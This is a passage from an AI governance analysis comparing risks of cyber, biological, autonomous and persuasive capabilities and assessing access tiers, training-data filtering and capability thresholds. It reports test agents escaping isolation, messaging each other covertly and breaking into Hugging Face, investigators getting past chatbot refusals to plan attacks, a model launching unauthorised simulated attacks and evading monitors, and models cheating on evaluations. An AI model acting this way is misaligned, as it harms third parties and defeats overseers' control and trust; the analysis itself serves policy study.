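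The trial provides even less evidence about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case for frontier models, or what novices could do with better tools built around the models. In the DNA assembly task, the models often recommended wrong sequences and materials, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Other obstacles may last longer, perhaps including the difficulty of learning hand movements from text. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, possibly because videos show those movements.

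The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It tested novice students, whereas a trained biologist can spot a model's errors and ask better questions. The models might therefore help a small group of experts more than they helped the students, which would call for different controls.

According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. Adding needless safeguards, as the trial might suggest they did, inconveniences some biologists, which is a far smaller harm than the epidemic that missing safeguards could contribute to. Bengio and colleagues describe a general "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive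 data may leave people exposed. The worse and less reversible the harm, the stronger the case for acting early and relaxing the rules later, as NIH did with recombinant DNA.

### Autonomous action

In the first two cases, a person decides to do harm and a model helps. AI agents are systems that carry out long series of actions on a computer without a person approving each one. In July 2026, a group of them broke into another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

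OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they reached the internet through a service that supplied them with software packages, and they used the same service to post messages to each other. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. Unable to solve them as intended, the agents looked for answers on other companies' systems. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, combined them with previously unknown flaws, and ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers.

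An investigation by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July, a week after the agents had taken over large parts of Hugging Face's systems and three days after Hugging Face had announced a breach.

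The known damage was limited. The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. Still, this was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, because an AI system acted outside its authorised limits and for days its developer failed to notice or stop it.

A rule that applies when a company releases a model would not have covered this one, because OpenAI had no release planned. The model was more dangerous in these tests than it would have been in a public product, because OpenAI had not applied the protections it uses in its public products. This contradicts the assumption behind such rules that a model is safest before the public can use it. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

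The incident also complicates the case for tight control, because it happened even though OpenAI alone decided who could use the model and under what conditions. One of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in July did not understand what that activity meant, and the company resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

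Outside scrutiny came later, and OpenAI set its scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May. Platformer points out that no rule required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did. For this capability, then, someone other than the model's holder has to be able to inspect development while it is under way, because restricting how many people hold the model is not enough.

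### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with either an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

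The human persuaders had every incentive to win. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, received pay for about eight hours of research on average, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still moved opinion more than any group of humans:

| Human persuaders | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
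| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This reduced the AI's lead over them, but the lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

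In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the non-political chat, a conversation with the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and one with a professional fundraiser by 6.6 pence.

Most of this effect faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations was also gone. Persuasion is therefore much more reversible than an epidemic, at least after a single conversation. Its consequences may be irreversible, however, since a vote cast the day after a conversation still counts if the voter's opinion later drifts back. The experiments also did not test what happens when people talk to the same system every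 day.

The participants were also paid volunteers who gave a stranger their full attention, which few campaigns can expect from voters.

Persuasion differs most from the other capabilities in how concentrated control affects the danger. Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways it could strengthen people who are already powerful. Rich campaigns and governments could get the best systems first. Or, even if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems could tilt public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. This second danger grows as the number of suppliers falls. Cheap, wide access could help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals, but it would also help fraudsters.

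### Four profiles compared

The table compares the four capabilities. Its last two rows are judgements, and someone who weighed the features differently could reach other conclusions.

| | Cyber attack | Biological weapons | Autonomous action | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | From theft to the failure of vital services | Possibly an epidemic | Limited in July 2026, perhaps far worse with stronger models | Small per conversation, larger across an electorate |
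| Reversibility | Partial | Very low once a disease spreads | Depends on whether someone can still stop the system | High for opinions, low for election results |
| Who could cause it | Anyone with a capable model and a target | Fewer people, because laboratory skill is still a barrier | Anyone who trains or runs a capable agent, even without meaning harm | Anyone with a capable model and an audience |
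| Gain for defenders | Large, if they repair flaws quickly | Slower, because vaccines and treatments take time | Good monitoring, if the developer uses it | Rivals can reply with the same tools |
| Marginal risk | Large compared with unaided novices, smaller compared with open-weight models | Uncertain for novices with mid-2025 models, unknown for later ones | Large, because ordinary software doesn't pick its own targets | About 4 to 6 points more than skilled people, most of it temporary |
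| Harm before release | Yes, during tests | Mainly through theft or a dishonest employee | Yes | Possible, if a model sways the people assessing it |
| Structure it seems to favour | Tight control at first, with early access for defenders | Tight control | Tight control with outside inspection | Open or federated, with rules on use |
| Where the features conflict | Restriction also weakens defenders | Severity favours control, but the evidence of added risk is weak | The body in control may be the source of the harm | Wide access helps fraudsters, narrow access concentrates influence |

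The capabilities can't be ranked on a single scale from safe to dangerous. Biological harm is the hardest to reverse, yet the best trial found no clear increase in what novices could complete. Persuasion looks milder on most rows, but it is the only capability for which giving control to a single authority could itself be dangerous. The matched approach depends on this kind of difference.

The table gives uneven support to the case for several structures, though. Three of the four profiles lean towards some form of tight control and differ mainly in who else should have access and who should inspect. A supporter of strict control could accept the whole table and still put every frontier model under one authority, leaving persuasion to election and consumer law. The case for several structures is stronger when the comparison includes narrow systems such as the CERN physics model, which would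 score low on almost every row.

### Whether the risk lies in the model or in its use

All of this assumes that a capability has a risk profile, which an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University disputes. The essay argues that harm comes from the interaction of a model with people, organisations and the conditions around them, so a regulator who concentrates on the model may appear to reduce a hazard without protecting anyone. It describes as compelling many of the criticisms of model-centred governance that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made in 2024, although it aims to structure the dispute rather than settle it. Such critics also say that restrictions on models hold back useful applications and scientific research.

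The essay makes a comparison with Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people in 2005. After the levees broke, engineers built a $14.5 billion flood control system. But weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths, and better levees didn't fix those problems. The essay recommends starting from the harm and working back to where someone could prevent it, which may be in a hospital's procedures or a profession's training rather than in the model.

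Much of the evidence on the four capabilities supports this view of how harm arises. A model that writes a persuasive message about a donation can't determine whether the money will go to a charity or a thief. AISI could not say what Mythos Preview would do to a defended network, because that depends on the defenders. The language models in the biology trial did well on written tests but much less well when students used them. Even the model behind the Hugging Face attack behaved differently when the instructions and software around it were different.

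A model's risk profile can change even if the model doesn't, because four of the profile's six parts (reversibility, who could cause the harm, what defenders gain, and marginal risk) also depend on the state of the world. For example, the same cyber capability would have a milder profile if most companies repaired their software within a day. Under the matched approach, institutions would therefore have to revise profiles when circumstances change.

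The best place to stop a harm may not be where it originates, so institutions may need to govern more than uses. In the July incident, there was no customer or outside user to regulate, and only OpenAI could have isolated the agents or ended the test. With an engineered disease, a law against misuse would punish the culprit after the disease had spread. And when millions of people can use a model, supervising a few developers is much easier than supervising all of its users. The Knight essay reports a similar argument, that measures taken during training and release can reduce later misuse.

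One of the essay's own examples supports this. Car makers have to design for "ordinary abuse", meaning misuse they can foresee, even if the contract forbids it. Their duty takes full account of how people really drive.

Restricting the capability itself works less well for persuasion. A developer can't remove a model's ability to argue without ruining it for teachers, lawyers and charities. But a messaging platform could limit how fast automated accounts send messages, and an election regulator could punish deception. The harm is recoverable enough, and the legitimate uses common enough, that governance can rely mainly on rules about use.

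Outsiders can also oversee how a developer prevents harm. The Knight essay's second criticism is that current frameworks let companies assess and manage their own risks, although they lack independence and their internal routines can filter out information that regulators need. OpenAI's handling of the May warnings fits that description. A regulator could accept that the laboratory is the right place to stop a runaway agent and still insist that someone other than the developer have the power to halt the test.

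## Whether a general-purpose model can be governed one capability at a time

The third premise in the argument for matching is that institutions can govern AI capabilities separately. This is hardest to satisfy for general-purpose models. The parameters that let a frontier model repair a hospital's software also let it attack the hospital's network, and nobody can yet reliably remove one ability without damaging the other. A governance structure chosen for a model's most dangerous ability may therefore restrict all its other abilities too.

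In mid-2026, the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's main Mythos and Fable models after saying that it had found a way around their safeguards, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*. The government objected to harmful uses, but its controls applied to whole models, so they also affected the harmless work people did with them. Mythos 5 became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations once the government approved, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

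Developers and researchers can avoid this kind of bundling in three main ways. They can offer different users the same model with different safeguards, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or build separate models for dangerous work.

### One model under two names

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic announced in September 2026, are the same model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that they differ in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is only for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

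Anthropic knows which account sent each request and chooses safeguards based on that account's approvals. If the account has only Fable, automatic filters check whether the request concerns risky work in cybersecurity or biology. Fable answers harmless requests, and a weaker model answers the ones the filters flag. ITPro reported that the weaker model was Claude Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 came out in June. An approved Mythos user can send a request that Fable's filters would flag and get an answer from the full model. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos exchanges for 30 days so that it can look for misuse.

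This makes little difference to most users. On a set of scientific research tasks, the public version of the next model, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks that triggered Fable's safeguards. But researchers in some fields are affected much more than the average suggests. Fable has blocked professional queries in biology and drug development, and Anthropic told researchers in those fields to use its weaker Opus models while it set up an access programme for them with the US government. The life-sciences software company IntuitionLabs reports that a change to the filters in August cut biology diversions by roughly 85%, which suggests that the earlier filters had caught a lot of work Anthropic didn't consider dangerous.

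OpenAI's Astra works on the same principle. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that, at launch, the public version could review code for security flaws but would not write exploits, which are working attacks on a flaw. People who defend computer systems can get fuller access through OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which has a basic tier called Blue and a more permissive one called Red.

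OpenAI applies Astra's ordinary safeguards unless the organisation has Red approval, an administrator has turned Daybreak on for particular employees or projects, and the employee has switched it on for the request. A bank's security team can therefore test the bank's own network with few refusals while a colleague in marketing uses the same model under those safeguards.

Companies can also withhold the model and supply only its results. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the worst risk arises when a user can instruct a model directly. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product receive a list of flaws and suggested patches from Mythos 5, but they can't ask Mythos to attack anything. This restricts users more than a filter does, because the product has no place to type a dangerous request. The approach suits work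 with a predictable output, such as a patch, and would be much less useful to a researcher who doesn't know in advance what to ask for.

### Who gets in, and who decides

Anthropic sorts security professionals into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming reported flaws | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and payment networks between banks |
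| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government |

Applicants must provide more evidence for riskier access. An individual who wants Defense Access must show a government identity document and describe the work. For Red Team Access, an organisation must also attest to background checks and company-controlled devices, and offer proof of competence such as recognised certificates. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify anyone for the top tier, since most such organisations only need to defend their systems. Some uses are forbidden at every level, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data.

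OpenAI says it considers identity, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A contract with the company doesn't guarantee admission. Fortune (2026) reported that the small group with full access at Astra's launch included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name them. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether OpenAI had followed its criteria.

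These criteria are sensible, but the companies that wrote them also apply them. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time at its sole discretion, and a rejected applicant's remedy is to reapply after seven days. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. A security firm that OpenAI turns down may lose business to an approved rival.

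The filters also block some honest users inside the programmes. Many defenders met high refusal rates across frontier models in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), and Anthropic warns approved users that its filters may still block permitted work. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* likewise acknowledges "high friction" for some researchers, and offers a less restricted service to select institutions after reviewing their biosafety and security controls. A small laboratory without a compliance office will find that review harder to pass than a large laboratory will.

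Tiered access varies only one of the four things that a governance structure settles, which is who may use the model. At every tier, the same company builds the model, makes the rules and does most of the checking. Someone who wanted joint international control of cyber capabilities and open development of everything else would get neither from tiered access.

A law could change part of this by having a public licensing body decide who is admitted to the top tier, or by letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company. Anthropic's joint reviews with the US government are a small step in that direction, although they cover only one tier and involve only one government.

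### What gets past the safeguards

Tiered access works only if people in the lower tiers can't use capabilities reserved for the higher ones. In OpenAI's tests, 8.5% of attempts to get around Astra's refusals succeeded. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a persistent user gives the company more chances to notice, but the calculation shows why refusals are not enough on their own.

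The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested such protections in spring 2026 by covertly using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to plan hypothetical attacks. It randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four at some point refused, removed information or suspended an account, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators still obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours.

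GAO consulted experts, visited sites and judged the plans largely viable, though some contained errors such as misplaced roads. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO official Kevin Walsh told an in-house interviewer that the products were "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them".

The tests are weaker evidence of how much danger the chatbots added. GAO found that the details were not novel and that many were already on the internet. It thought the chatbots had contributed speed, doing in hours what could have taken weeks or months, and some ideas that basic research would not readily have turned up. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes both findings.

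But GAO had no comparison group doing the same planning with a search engine, so it could only estimate the time saved. When Anthropic asked whether AI had done better than an ordinary search, GAO replied that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside its scope, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently distinguish ChatGPT's contribution from what the investigators knew or found elsewhere. GAO also ran only one test per chatbot, which is too few to draw statistical conclusions or rank the companies.

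The models were also older. OpenAI later gave Astra the requests that had produced 325 of the responses, and said that Astra generally refused more of them or answered more safely. No outsider has verified this.

The results still pose a problem for governance by capability, because an attack plan of this kind draws on ordinary abilities such as finding places, comparing dates and organising a list of tasks. A company can put exploit writing in a restricted tier because few people need it and a filter can often recognise it. Trip planning is too widely used for that, so the company has to recognise the purpose of the request, which a user can hide.

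### When the user asks for nothing harmful

In September, AISI found another gap, one that does not depend on who the user is. It reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, though only in simulations, so no real system was harmed. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that the intended target relies on. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) that a pre-release Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

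AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber filters. It did the same in tests in July, which OpenAI explained was to measure the model's underlying capability. We therefore can't infer from the results how often a customer's copy of Astra would behave this way. The results do show that the filters block the dangerous ability without removing it, and that a model can use that ability when the person in charge never asked it to.

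Access tiers are based on how far a company trusts each user, so they offer little protection when the model itself exceeds its limits. The user might be an honest engineer who is authorized to run it. OpenAI addresses this problem mainly by training the model to stay within its limits and monitoring it whenever it uses tools for outside customers.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra respected security boundaries better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests. This seems to contradict AISI's finding, but the two may be compatible, because AISI counted completed attacks, and a more skilful model finishes more of the attacks it starts, even if it starts fewer. The pre-release version may also have differed from the one OpenAI sold. Either way, monitoring may get harder. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers told it to attempt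 sabotage, and that it revealed less incriminating information in its written reasoning than its predecessor did.

### Why tiers fail once the weights are public

Every step of tiered access depends on the company running the model, so anyone who has downloaded the weights can skip them all. The downloaded model still has the refusals its developer trained into it, but further training can remove them, and past methods of making refusals permanent have been fragile.

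An open-weight release therefore gives everyone the same level of access. A developer can write different licence terms for different users, but a licence only deters people who worry about being sued. Anyone who steals the weights gets the same access as if they had been published, which is why OpenAI encrypts stored copies of Astra and has tightened the isolation around its development.

Tiers at one company also lose much of their value if people can download an equally capable model elsewhere. AISI estimated that open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which suggests roughly how long a restriction can protect anyone. Defenders can do a lot in four months if they get the restricted model at the start.

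### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A user who gets past a model's filters cannot extract information the model never learned. Excluding data from training affects the model's parameters, so unlike tiered access, it can still work after the developer publishes them.

The best-known example is Evo 2, a biological model that the Arc Institute, an American research organisation, and its partners trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life. They published its weights in 2025. They had left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, because a model trained on them might help someone design a dangerous virus. In their tests, Evo 2 performed poorly on the excluded viruses, as they had intended. It could still work on bacteria and human genes.

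In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues recovered some of the missing ability by training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. The exclusion therefore protects against people who lack the data or skill to do this, but much less against a well-equipped laboratory.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested the same idea on language models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with material related to biological threats removed. To find that material, they first used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents and then ran a classifier on only those, so the filtering took little compute compared with training the model.

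The filtered models knew much less about the excluded subject, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on text about biological threats. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, or fragments of words. Safeguards that developers add after training had typically failed within a few dozen steps, and the filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best of them.

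This is the strongest evidence that a developer can separate a capability before publishing a model, but it has two large limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation, for example through a search tool, so filtering protects best where the information is hard to find. The models were also small compared with frontier models, and a larger one might work out more of the missing material from the chemistry and biology left in its training data.

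Excluding training data works much better for some subjects than others. Detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses is a small part of biology, and most people never need it. But a model finds flaws in software using the same understanding of code that it needs to write software, so removing every text that taught it to attack programs would probably ruin it as a programming tool. Persuasion is hard to exclude for the same reason, because it draws on the skills a model needs for ordinary writing.

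Filtering also removes the ability for everyone. A vaccine researcher can apply for access to Mythos, but access to a filtered model would not give her the information about her virus that was filtered out. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for such people, but this would be expensive, and the developer would then need tiered access to control who used it.

### Controls on the data itself

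Excluding data from one model accomplishes little if another developer can download the same data and train on it. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* in 2026, proposes grading the data instead of the models. Most biological data would remain open. The strictest of its five levels would apply to the small fraction that could teach a model how to make a virus more dangerous, such as measurements linking changes in a virus's genes to how easily it spreads. Approved researchers would work with such data in secure computing environments.

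The scheme resembles the containment levels that the 1976 guidelines set for recombinant DNA experiments, except that it restricts information. It also makes the third premise easier to satisfy. A dataset on viral transmission covers one subject, whereas a frontier model covers thousands, so an institution can restrict the dataset without affecting people who use a model for spreadsheets or translation. Most data could stay open while a few datasets are tightly controlled, which tiered access to a single model doesn't achieve.

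Controls can keep new measurements from spreading, but they can't withdraw what laboratories have already published, so their timing matters a great deal. Many countries would also have to agree to them, because a laboratory that posts its results openly supplies every developer. Controls would also slow the work of biologists, who have relied on sharing data quickly, particularly in epidemics. A committee that takes weeks to approve access could do real harm during an outbreak.

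### Separate models for dangerous work

A developer could also put a dangerous ability in a separate model. Each specialist model would then have a single risk profile, so an institution could require a license for a virology model but not for a translation model. A general assistant with only ordinary knowledge could send requests to the specialist models when its user had the right approvals.

General models keep their cyber abilities when companies sell specialised cyber models alongside them. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* calls GPT-5.6-Cyber a cybersecurity-specific model, but according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, OpenAI built it on the general model GPT-5.6 Sol and designed it to refuse fewer risky requests. OpenAI now has another product to restrict, and the general model still needs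 its own safeguards. GPT-6 Cyber, the successor to GPT-5.6-Cyber, requires further approval even for organisations that already have Red access, so in practice the specialist model is another access tier.

Building a specialist model keeps a dangerous capability separate only if general models lack that capability. This condition was easy to meet when general models were poor at all technical work. Now Astra, a general model, has cyber abilities that OpenAI won't release to the public, and customers generally prefer one assistant to a dozen. A government could forbid developers to train general models in certain fields, but it would have to inspect their training data to check that they complied, and in cybersecurity it would again face the problem of shared skills.

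Governing capabilities separately is more realistic in the natural sciences. Models such as Evo 2 and CERN's planned physics model learn from data that contain little about other subjects, so an institution can decide how to share each one without also deciding how to share a chatbot. But a general model that can operate a specialized model may let a novice use a tool that previously took years of training. The specialized model's risk therefore depends partly on which general models exist.

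### For whom the separations hold, and for how long

Tiered access works well enough to let a company sell a model it would otherwise have to withhold. Anthropic first limited Mythos-class capabilities to a handful of organisations, then released a public version with safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Millions of people could then use the model for ordinary work without the permissions that defenders need. The filters are probably a serious obstacle for a casual user who might do something foolish. But the GAO tests suggest that a patient user with a harmful purpose can still get part of what the companies mean to withhold, at least where the material is public and the skills required are ordinary.

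The effort also has to spread to more models each year. By early October, Anthropic's verification programme covered its ordinary Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos, and its test results show why. Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 did better than Mythos 5.1 on all three of the cyber and biology tests that Anthropic reports for both:

| Score without Fable's safeguards | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
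| Simulated cyber operations | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| Rediscovering known software flaws | 78.3% | 81.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 79.1% | 82.6% |

These are the company's own tests, and a model that does well on them won't necessarily cause harm. Still, an ability that needed a special programme in September was present in a mainstream product within weeks. Restricting one exceptional model is manageable, but companies will soon have to restrict the same ability in everything they sell, and open-weight models will eventually have it too.

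Excluding hazardous data from training could last longer, because it doesn't depend on keeping a server secure. It works only against people who can't obtain the missing data, and only while the data remain scarce. It is therefore most promising for biology, where a delay is also most valuable because the harm is hardest to reverse. There is no equivalent for cyber capabilities, so a developer who wants to keep them from the public has to withhold the model's weights.

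The third premise therefore holds for access to a model, but mostly not for possession of its weights. A company can let one customer use a model to write exploits and another use it only to check code, but it can't release only the part of Astra that writes letters. Whoever decides who may hold a general-purpose model's weights has to make one decision for all its abilities, and that decision will usually depend on the most dangerous ability they can't remove.

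## What happens when a capability is misjudged

If one decision has to cover everything a general-purpose model can do, misjudging its most dangerous ability can lead to the wrong decision about the whole model. The argument for matching therefore depends especially on its fourth premise, that institutions can judge risks in time to act.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

AI companies make these judgements mainly with capability thresholds, which are levels of measured or suspected ability that trigger stricter rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. To be listed, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A severe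 danger is one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in 2025 because it didn't meet these criteria.

A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold creates an unprecedented kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

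OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results, can order a deeper investigation by experts, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's top management makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. The scores inform the decision but don't determine it, and words such as "many" and "hardened" in the threshold definitions are open to interpretation.

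OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical. While this was still uncertain, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, added protection for the model's weights, and began monitoring Astra wherever it acted as an agent, including in training.

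On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but it might have seen those flaws in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that no earlier model had received this rating.

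This supports the fourth premise. OpenAI went from suspicion to a finding in 25 days, before release, and tightened its controls at the first sign of danger. But the warning came only after OpenAI had built Astra and its staff were working with it. The company had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, so it had about seven months to prepare for the next level.

OpenAI did not finish the rules in those months. Under the 2025 framework, it must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Ten days later OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra under new security requirements, and four days after that it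 declared Astra Critical. The requirements may well have been adequate, but OpenAI had published no Critical standard in advance, so outsiders had nothing to compare them with.

OpenAI has since begun to make the judgement more often. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from isolated research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company has also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

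Some thresholds are hard to apply in time, even in principle. One of OpenAI's signs of Critical self-improvement is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. The acceleration would be months old before OpenAI could confirm it, so OpenAI pairs this sign with an earlier one, an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists.

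### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological ability. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. A single rating for "biology" would hide the difference between familiar dangers from many possible attackers, which CB-1 covers, and dangers nobody has prepared for from a few capable teams, which CB-2 covers.

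Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 places their shared model above CB-1 and below CB-2, though "with some uncertainty". Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Anthropic had faced a similar doubt with Claude Opus 4. Its *System card* (2025) reports that the company could not rule out that the model had crossed an earlier threshold for help with such weapons, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards that a positive finding would have required. With Mythos 5.1, Anthropic instead went with its best estimate. The doubt may have been smaller the second time, or acting on it may have become more expensive.

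The difference fits a wider change in Anthropic's policy. Since February 2026, the policy has put less emphasis on determining whether a model has crossed particular thresholds and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on the company's evaluation of Mythos Preview. An overall assessment can include evidence that no threshold covers, but it is harder for outsiders to check because no single result obliges the company to act.

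### What the tests can't settle

METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on many tasks, and the estimate depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
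| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None, because the tasks can't measure so far |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours, one of three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, with nearly seven working weeks. METR considers none of the three robust. If a law imposed strict rules on any model with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under the lowest estimate and covered under the other two. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the work, which is a reason to use the lowest estimate, but finding a forbidden shortcut is also a skill that matters for security.

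A model that fails a test for a dangerous ability may still succeed in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that any decision that relies on a model staying below a threshold needs a large safety margin. In its framework, OpenAI likewise treats one round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

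A model may also recognise a test and perform differently than it would in real conditions, which the framework calls "sandbagging". OpenAI's remedy is to test in a way that overcomes the problem, or to assume a higher score than it observed. Anthropic found no sandbagging when it monitored Mythos 5.1, but the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

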